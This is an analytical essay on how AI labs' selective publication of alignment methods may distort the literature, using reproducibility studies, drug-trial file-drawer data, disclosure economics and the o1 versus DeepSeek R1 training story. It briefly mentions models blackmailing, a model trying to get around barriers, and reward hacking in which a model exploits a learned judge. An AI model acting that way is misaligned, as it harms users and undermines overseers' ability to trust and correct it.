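Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their collection, although these contain much of what labs disclose about the safety of their models. They also noticed that their data seemed to lack the final version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback. With about 13,000 citations, that paper is one of the most influential on alignment methods.

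A newer study examines AI unicorns, which are private companies worth more than $1 billion. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues posted it as a preprint in July 2026, before peer review. Celina Zhao described the study in *Science*, and Roughly Daily quotes her report at length in *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*.

Researchers identified 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, which usually indicates a leading role. They found 2,077, of which 1,389 had passed peer review. More than half of the companies had no such publication, and together the unicorns accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers published in 2025.

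These figures show that unicorns publish little, but not that they publish less than before. They also reveal little about frontier labs as a group. The study excludes Google DeepMind because it belongs to a public company, but includes many unicorns that sell applications and have never trained a frontier model. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all the citations, yet only eight researchers at the company, which has roughly 4,500 employees, had written five or more of the qualifying papers.

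Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the study also left out blog posts and technical reports. He describes a "blogification" of research, in which companies announce findings on their own websites because peer review takes too long. This is a serious omission for alignment research. A count of papers and preprints could miss *Teaching Claude Why*, which explains Anthropic's remedies for blackmail and is more useful to other developers than many journal articles.

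Ghosh thinks the form of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and build on its work.

### Evidence of greater openness

AI research papers have become much better documented. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to check whether each paper described or provided what another team would need to repeat the work, such as code, data and hardware details. They tested this method against papers that people had labelled and checked a further 160 papers by hand.

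Among papers that reported experiments, the share that provided code and used openly available data rose from 11% to 64%. The researchers estimated that the share of results other teams could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%.

They didn't try to reproduce the results themselves. Instead, they relied on an earlier study by a team that included one of them, Odd Erik Gundersen. That team had successfully reproduced 86% of papers with both open code and open data, and 33% of papers with open data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and about 27% had open data only. The estimate for that year is therefore:

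(0.64 × 86%) + (0.27 × 33%) ≈ 64%

This calculation is fragile because the 86% figure comes from six successes in seven attempts and the 33% figure from five in fifteen. It also assumes that these rates were the same at every conference and in every year. But the increase in shared code and data doesn't depend on those assumptions, and it began before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists for authors.

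Published papers can become more open while companies become more secretive. Coakley and colleagues could examine only published papers. If a lab stops submitting papers on its most valuable methods, the average quality of documentation at conferences doesn't fall, and it may even rise if those papers would have lacked code. The finding is good evidence that published AI research has improved, but it doesn't measure how much research is withheld.

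The safety work that labs publish is stronger evidence against a general retreat into secrecy, because it includes many findings that reflect badly on their own models. Examples include Anthropic's blackmail results and OpenAI's figures on how often GPT-6 Astra still tried to get around barriers.

Disclosures about a model's failings are only indirect evidence about successful methods that a lab withholds. A lab could report honestly what its model does wrong and still keep the best remedy to itself. The public would then see a large and growing record of problems without a matching record of solutions.

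### The missing denominator

To know how much labs withhold, outsiders would need to know what share of working methods they publish:

share published = published methods ÷ (published methods + unpublished methods)

Publication counts give at best the number of methods a lab has published, not the share of its methods that it publishes. Nobody outside the lab knows how many methods are unpublished, and staff inside may not know either, since a method might be a small change to a dataset that nobody wrote down.

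Suppose a lab finds 25 alignment methods one year and publishes 20 of them, or 80%. The next year, it publishes 15. If those are all the methods it found that year, the share it publishes has risen to 100%. If it found 60, the share has fallen to 25%. An outsider who counts papers sees the same fall from 20 to 15 in both cases.

A lab can publish more safety papers while disclosing a smaller share of its safety research, for example if its papers double while its research triples. Technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very quickly, so the amount of unpublished work has plausibly grown too. But papers per employee would be a poor proxy for the share of safety research that gets published, because many of the new staff build products and wouldn't be expected to publish.

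Counts also give every method equal weight, even though a lab could publish 95% of its methods and still withhold the most important one. In Strauss and colleagues' data, OpenAI's papers received an average of 278 citations each, compared with 22 for papers from the universities. Citations are a rough measure of usefulness, and a famous company attracts them more easily, but the gap suggests that a few papers from a leading lab can influence the field more than dozens of others.

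Papers published after an embargo can provide a little information about what labs withheld. If a lab included the date when a method first worked, outsiders could measure the delay. With enough such papers, they could estimate how many methods were under embargo at a given time. This estimate would only be a minimum, because it would leave out methods that labs never publish.

Safety papers and capability papers may also follow different trends, as OpenAI's Charter predicted. Parameter counts and computing power are mostly facts about capability, so a decline in their disclosure is weak evidence that labs are withholding alignment methods. The growth in companies' alignment research is some evidence against this, but a count of safety papers doesn't distinguish a new test for deception from a training method that makes a model less deceptive.

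A lab has more reason to publish a safety test than a training method, because the test lets other researchers find problems in every company's models, while the training method improves the lab's own product. Safety papers could therefore become more common while the most effective methods become harder to find. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern. They contain many pages of safety results but only briefly describe the training behind them.

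## How hidden successes distort what the literature shows

The best measurements of selective publication come from medicine, where a regulator sees trials that journals never print. A drug company that wants approval in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, state in advance what it will measure and how, and then report the results according to that plan. Researchers can compare the FDA's files with the published articles.

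Turner, Matthews and colleagues did this for 12 antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

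Of the 51 trials in the published articles, 48 (94%) appeared positive, compared with 38 of the 74 trials (51%) in the FDA's files.

Patients did better on the drugs than on a placebo in both the journals and the FDA's files. The researchers measured the benefit as an effect size, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals exaggerated the benefit by about a third.

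Missing trials explain only part of this. By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 in trials that reached journals and 0.15 in those that didn't, so leaving out the unpublished trials accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference. The rest came from articles that described their trials too favourably, for example by highlighting a good result instead of the main outcome the company had named in advance.

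Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies hadn't submitted the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but the pattern has held up. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants and found that 98% of positive trials were published in journals, compared with 48% of the others. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* cites a similar gap among 238 trials funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute, 86% compared with 53%.

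In *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal (1979), who later worked on the antidepressant study, proposed a way to judge how much damage the file-drawer effect could do. He calculated how many unseen null results it would take to overturn a published finding. If it would take thousands, a reader can probably trust the finding.

### When the best methods are missing

Alignment research has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so nobody can make the same comparison for it. A simple model with invented numbers can still show what happens when the missing results are the good ones, but it cannot estimate the size of the effect.

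Suppose researchers try many alignment methods and score each one for its effect. Zero means the method makes no difference, and a negative score means it makes the model worse. The scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero, so half the methods help and about one in six scores above 1.

If only methods that score between *a* and *b* reach the literature, the average published score is:

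average = [φ(*a*) − φ(*b*)] ÷ [Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)]

In this formula, φ is the height of the bell curve at a given score, and Φ is the share of methods below that score. The denominator is the share of methods that researchers publish. For example, if researchers publish all methods that score between 0 and 1 and no others, the average published score is (φ(0) − φ(1)) ÷ (Φ(1) − Φ(0)) = (0.399 − 0.242) ÷ (0.841 − 0.5) = 0.46.

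| Scores that reach the literature | Average published score | Share of effective methods missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | None |
| Above 0 | 0.80 | None |
| Below 1 | −0.29 | 32% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.46 | 32% |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0 | 32% |

Hiding only the failures, as in the antidepressant trials, raises the average from 0 to 0.80. Hiding only the best methods lowers it to −0.29, and a reader would conclude that the typical method does slight harm. Hiding both raises it to 0.46. The two errors partly cancel, so the reader gets a more accurate estimate of how well a typical method works than if labs had hidden only their failures.

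But the same reader would badly underestimate what is possible. The best of a hundred methods would score about 2.5 on average, while nothing in the literature would score above 1. The missing methods would be 32% of the effective ones but would account for 61% of their total benefit.

The errors from hiding failures and hiding successes can cancel completely. If researchers publish every result between −1 and 1 and no others, the average is exactly right but every method above 1 is missing, and checking the average would not reveal the gap. Turner and colleagues noted that no statistical test for selective reporting was known to reliably detect or rule out the bias, even in the ordinary case of hidden failures.

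These results depend heavily on the cutoff above which labs hide their methods. If labs hid failures and only those successes above 2, the average would be 0.72 and about 5% of effective methods would be missing. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would reduce the average to 0.24 and raise the missing share to 62%. Real labs also don't apply a strict cutoff. If they published half the methods above 1 and no failures, the average would be 0.66 and 16% of effective methods would be missing.

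The result also depends on the model's use of a normal distribution, which has few extreme scores. If a handful of methods provide most of the benefit, as is often true of inventions, hiding the top few would remove even more of the total. The model also assumes that one score can describe a method and that publication depends only on this score. However, a lab may withhold a mediocre method because nobody had time to write it up.

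### One success can be enough

Rosenthal's tolerance calculation suits a question about an average, such as how much a class of drugs helps the typical patient. One more trial rarely changes the answer much. Developers who want to stop a model from deceiving its users, however, need only one method that works well enough.

Suppose forty teams have published disappointing attempts to solve an alignment problem. A single unpublished success would make the claim "nobody knows how to solve it" false, even though it would barely change the average result. The published failures show that those forty attempts fell short, but neither they nor forty more could show that no lab has found something better.

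Partial disclosure can make a working method look like a failure. This is the opposite of the error in the antidepressant study, where 11 articles made weak trials look strong by changing which outcome they emphasised. A lab may announce a method but leave out the detail that makes it work, such as how it chooses examples or grades answers. Outsiders who try to reconstruct the method, as many did after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, may get poor results and reasonably publish them. Each of these papers would be honest, but together they could persuade readers that the whole approach is weak.

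### What a reader can infer from silence

An outsider usually knows only that a lab has published nothing about a promising method it could have tried, rather than having a misleading paper to interpret. Outsiders can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much to infer from this.

The following numbers are again invented. Before checking what a lab has published, an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that it never tried the method, a 30% chance that it tried and failed, and a 20% chance that it tried and succeeded. The lab publishes 10% of its failures. The chance that the lab has a working method, given that it has published nothing, is then:

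(0.20 × *w*) ÷ (0.50 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × *w*)

where *w* is the share of successes that the lab withholds.

For example, out of 100 training and safety methods, a lab might never try 50, fail with 30 and succeed with 20. It might then publish 3 of the failures.

- If it publishes 60% of its successes, that makes 12. It is silent about the other 85 methods, of which 8 work, so the chance is 9%.
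- If it publishes 10% of its successes, that makes 2. It is silent about the other 95 methods, of which 18 work, so the chance is 19%.

In the first case, silence cuts the chance of a hidden success from 20% to 9%, so an outsider can sensibly assume that the lab has nothing and start work. In the second case, silence lowers the chance only to 19%. Someone who learned to interpret silence when the lab was open, and interprets it the same way after the lab becomes secretive, will still put the chance at 9%, less than half the correct figure.

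Secrecy also changes the published success rate. The open lab publishes 15 results, of which 12 (80%) are successes, while the secretive lab publishes 5, of which 2 (40%) are successes. A reader who followed the lab through this change might conclude that its methods had stopped working, although it would be just as good at finding working methods as before. The 40% figure is the accurate one, because the lab succeeded with 20 of the 50 methods it tried. As in the bell curve model, the published average has become more accurate, but most of the working methods have disappeared from the record.

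The results of this calculation depend mostly on how far the publication rate for successes falls and on the assumed 50% chance that the lab never tried the method. If the publication rate fell only from 60% to 30%, the chance of a hidden success would rise from 9% to 15%. If outsiders knew that the lab had tried the method, the chance of a hidden success would be 23% for the open lab and 40% for the secretive one. The 40% is the same as the chance of success before the silence, because the secretive lab publishes successes and failures at the same rate, so its silence is not evidence about whether the method worked.

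The error grows when several labs could have tried the method. With five labs and the same numbers for each, an outsider using the old publication rate would estimate a 39% chance that at least one had a hidden success, while the new rate gives 65%. This calculation treats the labs as independent, but a method that works at one lab will probably work at another, and staff carry ideas between them. The true gap is therefore likely to be smaller, though still larger than the gap for a single lab.

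### Why silence isn't always bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that withholding information should count heavily against whoever withholds it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague about the number but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

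Smith's Stanford lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows how such secrecy collapses step by step. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only those with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then gains by revealing their grades, which lowers the silent students' average to 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 reveals theirs too. This continues until only the student with the worst grades has a reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

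*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman and a buyer, provided that communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something. Neither condition holds for alignment methods. If both did, labs would publish every method that worked, and outsiders could safely treat silence as failure.

#### Disclosure costs

Verrecchia added a cost to disclosure in a 1983 paper. As Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, explains, traders who see a firm stay silent can no longer tell whether it has bad news or has good news that it would cost too much to reveal. In Smith's version, the firm discloses any value above a threshold *T*, which satisfies:

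*T* − cost of disclosure = average of all values below *T*

If firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, firms with values below 20 stay silent and the market treats each of them as worth 10. If disclosure costs 30, the threshold rises to 60, and if it costs 50 or more, no firm discloses.

This explains why good news can stay hidden, but not why the best news would. With a fixed cost, the firms with the highest values always have the most reason to disclose. Smith notes that critics of the model often say the cost should depend on the firm's value. It surely does for a lab, since rivals gain more from copying an excellent method than a mediocre one.

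A small change to the example shows the difference. Suppose that publishing costs nothing for methods worth up to 60, but that rivals copy anything better, at a cost of 100 to the lab. The lab will never publish a method worth more than 60. It will also withhold poor methods, because outsiders think more highly of its silence than of a poor result. The threshold *T* is now the average value of everything it withholds, which consists of methods from 0 to *T* and methods from 60 to 100:

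*T* = (*T* × *T*/2 + 40 × 80) ÷ (*T* + 40) ≈ 49

The lab publishes only methods worth between 49 and 60. When it publishes nothing, outsiders who understood its incentives perfectly would estimate its method's value at 49, compared with 50 before it had the chance to publish. They would learn almost nothing from its silence, even though the lab withholds every excellent method it has. The numbers are invented, but economists know the pattern. Smith cites a 1990 paper by Wagenhofer, which found that a firm may disclose only moderate values when very good news would provoke a rival into harming it.

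A company's good news can provoke or discourage a rival, depending on what the rival can do with it. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* analyses a company that has found a cheaper way to make its product. If the company reveals how much cheaper the new method is, its competitor learns that it faces an efficient opponent and may retreat. But the competitor can also use part of what it learns to lower its own costs.

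A lab can separate these effects by publishing a result without the method, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's refusals of cybersecurity requests. The result may impress customers and discourage rivals without showing them how to match it. Unravelling may well occur for such results, since customers could assume the worst about a lab that published no safety figures, but customers have much less reason to demand the method.

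#### Doubt about what the firm knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. One of his answers, as Smith explains it, is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who doesn't know.

Suppose, in Grossman's apple example, that there is a 50% chance the seller never counted the apples. Buyers can then no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty. A seller who has counted labels any box with more than 41 apples, and buyers treat an unlabelled box as if it held 41. If the chance that the seller never counted is only 20%, the figure falls to 31. A missing label therefore lowers buyers' estimate less when the seller is more likely not to have counted.

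Outsiders seldom know which methods a lab has tried, so this doubt also protects labs. In the silence calculation, it is the 50% chance that the lab never tried the method. Dye's kind of doubt alone would hide bad news but not good news, because a lab with an excellent method would still publish it. Labs withhold their best methods only when the loss from publishing grows with the method's value.

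Differences in protection from competitors may explain why missing drug trials tend to be failures while missing alignment methods tend to be successes. Smith suggests that Dye's model suits pharmaceutical companies, because a successful drug brings monopoly power and revealing the success does the company little harm. Drug companies can therefore announce their successes and keep quiet about failures that outsiders may not know exist. A lab that announces how it trained its model has no comparable protection.

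### Whether firms hide their best inventions

Research on patents offers some evidence about whether firms withhold their best work. In *Little Patents and Big Secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) built a model in which firms protect large inventions mainly through secrecy when legal protection is limited. A rival can copy an invention from its patent but risks having to pay damages. That risk is often worth taking for a large invention but not for a small improvement, so the firm has most to lose by describing its most important work.

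The opposite argument, that firms patent their more valuable inventions, is equally reasonable. Patents cost money to obtain and defend, so they are worth obtaining only for valuable inventions. A patent also protects its holder if another firm makes the same discovery, which secrecy does not.

Mosel (2012), in *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection*, combined the two arguments and tested them on a 2004 survey of firms with fewer than 50 employees in 14 European countries. His results depended on how he measured an invention's importance. Firms whose product was new to the whole market were more likely to have sought a patent than firms whose product was new only to themselves. This pattern favours the view that firms patent their best work, and it held in every industry except information and communication technology.

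When Mosel instead measured importance by the share of a firm's sales that came from new products, he found an inverted U, in which firms were most likely to patent inventions of medium importance. As his model had predicted, the pattern depended on the strength of patent rights. Comparing Germany and Spain, he found the inverted U where those rights were relatively weak and a steady rise in patenting with importance where they were strong. None of his results supported the simplest form of the secrecy argument, in which firms patent small inventions and hide all the large ones.

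Mosel found the inverted U where legal protection is weak, as it is for training methods. The pattern resembles the case in which only middling methods reach the literature. But his evidence is indirect. The survey covered products that small firms had already put on sale, and it recorded whether a firm had sought a patent, not whether it had kept anything secret.

A research paper also offers less in return for disclosure than a patent does, because it brings no exclusive rights. If firms sometimes withhold their largest inventions even when they could patent them, labs plausibly withhold theirs more often.

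### How many methods are hidden at once

Some withheld methods do eventually appear, so the size of the gap depends on how long labs keep them back. If labs withhold methods at a steady rate, there is a simple way to work it out:

methods hidden at any time = methods withheld per month × average delay in months

As another illustration, suppose that each month labs together find four methods that they embargo for six months. At any time, the 24 methods found in the past six months would be hidden. If the labs doubled the embargo to a year, the number hidden would settle at 48, even though the labs were finding and withholding methods at the same rate.

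American patent law once made the opposite change, shortening the time that applications could stay secret. According to Georgia Tech, inventors who filed only in the United States could keep an application secret until its approval, typically 36 months after filing. From 2000 the law required publication after 18 months, although a loophole still let inventors keep their applications secret. If inventors filed 10,000 such applications a month and none used the loophole, the number hidden at any time would have fallen from 360,000 to 180,000.

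The average delay can be misleading when a few methods stay hidden for much longer than the rest. Suppose labs withhold 48 methods a year. They embargo 36 for six months and keep the other 12 hidden until somebody else discovers and publishes them five years later. At any given time, the first group accounts for 36 × 0.5, or 18, hidden methods and the second for 12 × 5, or 60, so a quarter of the methods withheld each year would make up more than three-quarters of the hidden total. An outsider who estimated the delay from papers that labs eventually published would see only the six-month embargoes and miss most of the hidden methods.

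The formula also assumes that labs find and withhold methods at a steady rate. If that rate doubled, the number of hidden methods would double within one embargo period, even if no lab changed its rules.

Delayed publication distorts the newest part of the literature most. In the bell curve example, if labs published every method that scores above 1, but only after six months, a literature covering five years of steady work would be missing about 3% of the effective methods. Among methods from the past six months, 32% of the effective ones would be missing. A historian of the field would hardly notice the gap, but it would affect a researcher choosing her next project much more, because she would rely mainly on those six months.

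## What outsiders got wrong about training reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, sometimes for thousands of words, before it gives an answer. OpenAI released its first one, o1, on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Over the next few months, many outside researchers guessed that OpenAI had rewarded each step of the model's reasoning and searched through branching trees of possible steps. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reached scores similar to o1's with a much simpler method, and published it.

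### OpenAI's published case for process rewards

The guess about step-by-step rewards came from credible research. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared outcome and process rewards on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. They trained one kind of reward model to predict whether a whole solution was correct, usually judged by its final answer. They trained the other kind to predict whether each step was correct, using about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions.

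An outcome reward gives full marks to a solution whose two mistakes happen to cancel out, and when a solution fails, the reward doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward identifies the first mistake in both cases.

To test the reward models, the researchers had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Three steps that each had a 90% chance of being correct would score 0.73, but if one of them had only a 10% chance, the score would fall to 0.08.

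The best process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 attempts at each question, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model. These two models had learned from different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds were trained on the same solutions, and process rewards still gave clearly better results.

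Lightman and colleagues also thought process rewards were better for alignment. Such rewards encourage reasoning that people have approved and can follow, while a model trained on outcomes might learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, which is called an alignment tax. The researchers said process rewards had a negative alignment tax because they improved results as well as safety. They cautioned that this might not hold outside mathematics.

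"Let's Verify Step by Step" never used its outcome or process rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. It deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work, so the reward models only chose among finished solutions. The paper was good evidence that process rewards help to pick answers, but much weaker evidence that they are the best way to train a reasoning model.

### The guesses about o1

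When OpenAI launched o1, it said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to improve its chain of thought, or written reasoning. OpenAI published some examples, along with charts in which o1's scores rose with more computing power, during training and while answering. It didn't say what it had rewarded or what data it had used.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, tried to work out the method by taking OpenAI's statements at face value. He concluded that OpenAI had used process rewards in training. He also thought that, while answering, o1 ran a shallow search in which a checker scored each possible next step.

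Less than four weeks after o1's release, Qin, Li and colleagues published *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a report on their first attempt to reproduce the model. They studied OpenAI's published examples and counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suggested that the model was reconsidering its approach. This looked to them like a search through a tree of reasoning steps, with backtracking after mistakes.

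The team therefore built such trees, using a small mathematics model to propose up to three next steps at each point, to a depth of ten steps. A full tree would have had 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps at its last level alone, so they used o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to judge each step and discard the bad ones. They then turned the trees into long solutions that included mistakes and corrections.

Training on 327 of these solutions gave the model 47.0% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 38.6% after training on direct solutions from the same trees. The team described its approach as the most crucial part of o1 that it had "successfully decoded", though it admitted elsewhere that it lacked the evidence to confirm its hypotheses about how o1's long reasoning worked. The experiment shows that a small model can learn more from corrected mistakes than from direct solutions, but it doesn't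 establish how OpenAI trained o1, because quite different methods could produce reasoning in the same style.

In November the group tried a shortcut called distillation, described in the second part of its series *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The group collected tens of thousands of solutions from o1 and trained another model to imitate them. That model solved 13 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. An early version of o1, o1-preview, solved 12, so the one-problem lead could easily be luck. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, solved 21.

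Huang and colleagues still rated tree search as one of the most effective ways to produce long reasoning, though it takes a lot of compute. They also complained that other teams were using distillation without saying so, which gave a "distorted picture of the field's progress". A team could match o1-preview this way without learning how OpenAI had trained it. In a footnote, Huang and colleagues said they would not fully disclose their own distillation either, and cited OpenAI's terms of use.

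In December 2024, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a "roadmap" for reproducing o1. In sections labelled as speculation, they wrote that OpenAI had more likely used a process reward model than an outcome reward model for long problems in mathematics and code. They also thought OpenAI had probably used tree search to generate training data, because simply sampling answers might be too inefficient for such long reasoning.

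Parts of the roadmap look better in hindsight. Zeng and colleagues expected OpenAI to check answers during training with outside tools, for example by running code. They also thought that o1 answered questions by revising a single line of reasoning rather than searching a tree. Their definition of tree search was broad enough to include generating several complete answers and keeping the best, which is fairly close to what DeepSeek later did.

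### Lambert changes his mind

Lambert had already begun to doubt his first reading. In early December 2024, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he concluded that someone could probably build o1 using only large-scale reinforcement learning, without process rewards or explicit search.

One of OpenAI's charts had been a major reason to suspect that o1 used search. It showed o1's accuracy rising with the computing power used to answer, which suggested that OpenAI could control the amount of search. Lambert realised that OpenAI could have made the same chart without any such control, by asking o1 each question many times, sorting the answers by length, and calculating the accuracy for each length.

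He had another reason from his own work. He had helped develop Tülu 3, an open model whose training included rewards for correct final answers. When his team ran this part of the training longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that", much as o1 did.

He still thought part of his first guess was right: that OpenAI used other language models to find mistakes in o1's reasoning and suggest how to continue, at least when the final answer was wrong. In a footnote, he allowed that OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples.

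Lambert thought OpenAI's launch of o1 had led people to believe it used search. One reader disagreed, having at first assumed there was no search because OpenAI called o1 a model rather than a system and each example showed a single line of reasoning. Lambert's early posts then persuaded this reader otherwise. A respected outsider's mistaken guess can therefore spread to people who had read the original evidence correctly.

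### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The report also describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A simple program gave a reward of 1 to each correct final answer and 0 to each wrong one. For math questions, it compared the answer with a known solution, and for programming questions, it ran the code on test cases. The discussion below leaves out a second reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, because it cancels out when every answer earns it.

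DeepSeek then compared each answer with the other 15, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is then 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary, is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

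| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

Training makes the model more likely to write the tokens in answers with a positive advantage, meaning answers that scored above the average for that question, and less likely to write those in answers with a negative one. It also limits how much a single update can change the model. A rare correct answer to a hard question has a large effect because it scores far above the average. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

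If a model checks its work more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, training will gradually make checking more common, even though nobody tells the model which steps were good. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it trained, and it began to reconsider its own steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually needs a second large model to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. DeepSeek left out this second model to save memory and computing power. Such estimates are also unreliable for reasoning models, because these models may reverse an early conclusion thousands of words later.

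The simple recipe taught R1-Zero to reason, but DeepSeek needed more than that to make the finished R1 behave well. R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read, so DeepSeek added supervised examples and another round of reinforcement learning. No simple program can check helpfulness or harmlessness, so it used learned reward models for those. It used their rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 training steps, because it found that with more steps the model could learn to exploit them.

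DeepSeek's own disclosure was incomplete too. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, published the next day, Lambert noted that the report left out the training data and the exact form of the rewards. He still thought it had finally given researchers a clear paper to build on, where previously they had "potentially misleading blog posts". A later version of the report supplied much of the missing detail, listing for example 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming questions.

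### The methods that DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek had also tried the two methods that outsiders attributed to o1, but gave them up early in R1's development. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the reasoning behind several research projects, summarises DeepSeek's reasons.

"DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning" gave three objections to process rewards. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, it is difficult to judge whether a step halfway through a solution is right. Third, if a learned model does the judging, the model in training finds ways to earn high scores without reasoning well, a problem called reward hacking, and retraining the judge to prevent this complicates training.

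DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used it to play Go at a superhuman level. The search needs a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer is, but DeepSeek found this model hard to train. Without good estimates, the search didn't steadily improve the main model.

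Companies usually leave out negative results like this one. It was valuable because it covered methods that other teams were trying.

### How strong the case is

OpenAI did not confirm how it trained o1, so outsiders can't be certain that their early guesses about it were wrong. R1 shows that a company can train a strong reasoning model without process rewards or tree search, but not that OpenAI did so.

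DeepSeek's failures with process rewards add only a little evidence about how o1 was trained. OpenAI had worked on process rewards for longer and might have overcome the same problems. One of DeepSeek's objections was that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. This matters less in mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues had trained their model to put each step on a new line. OpenAI might also have used process rewards at one stage of training and outcome rewards at another.

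Theory gives outcome rewards some support. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that researchers had invested heavily in step-by-step data because they believed learning from outcomes was fundamentally harder. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data as the reasoning gets longer. This rules out an exponential gap, but a polynomial gap can still be large. If the extra data grew with the square of the number of steps, a 100-step problem could need 10,000 times as much data.

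On 25 January 2025, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published SimpleRL, a small-scale version of the same approach (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025). The team said it had finished many of its experiments before R1 appeared and had independently arrived at a similar recipe, using PPO instead of GRPO.

SimpleRL used reinforcement learning on only 8,000 MATH problems with known answers to train a model with about 7 billion weights. The model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Supervised training on the same problems instead lowered the average to 26.5%. A competing model trained with a learned reward model and far more data reached 48.9%.

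The HKUST team published five days after R1, so outsiders have only its word for the timing. The claim is plausible, though, because Lambert's team had already trained Tülu 3 with outcome rewards, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, which also used neither tree search nor process rewards, on the same day as R1. Some researchers may have gone in the wrong direction because of OpenAI's silence, but others still found a simple method that worked.

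Outsiders probably overestimated how complex a reasoning model needs to be. In the bell curve model of hidden successes, an unpublished method leaves a gap in the literature. Here, researchers filled that gap with the nearest published success, a sound result about choosing answers that they mistakenly applied to training.

### How long the misreading lasted and what it cost

R1 appeared 130 days after o1. Lambert changed his mind after about 12 weeks, and some teams may never have believed in process rewards or tree search. The misreading therefore lasted about three to four months for researchers who followed the subject closely, and probably longer for those who had built projects around it.

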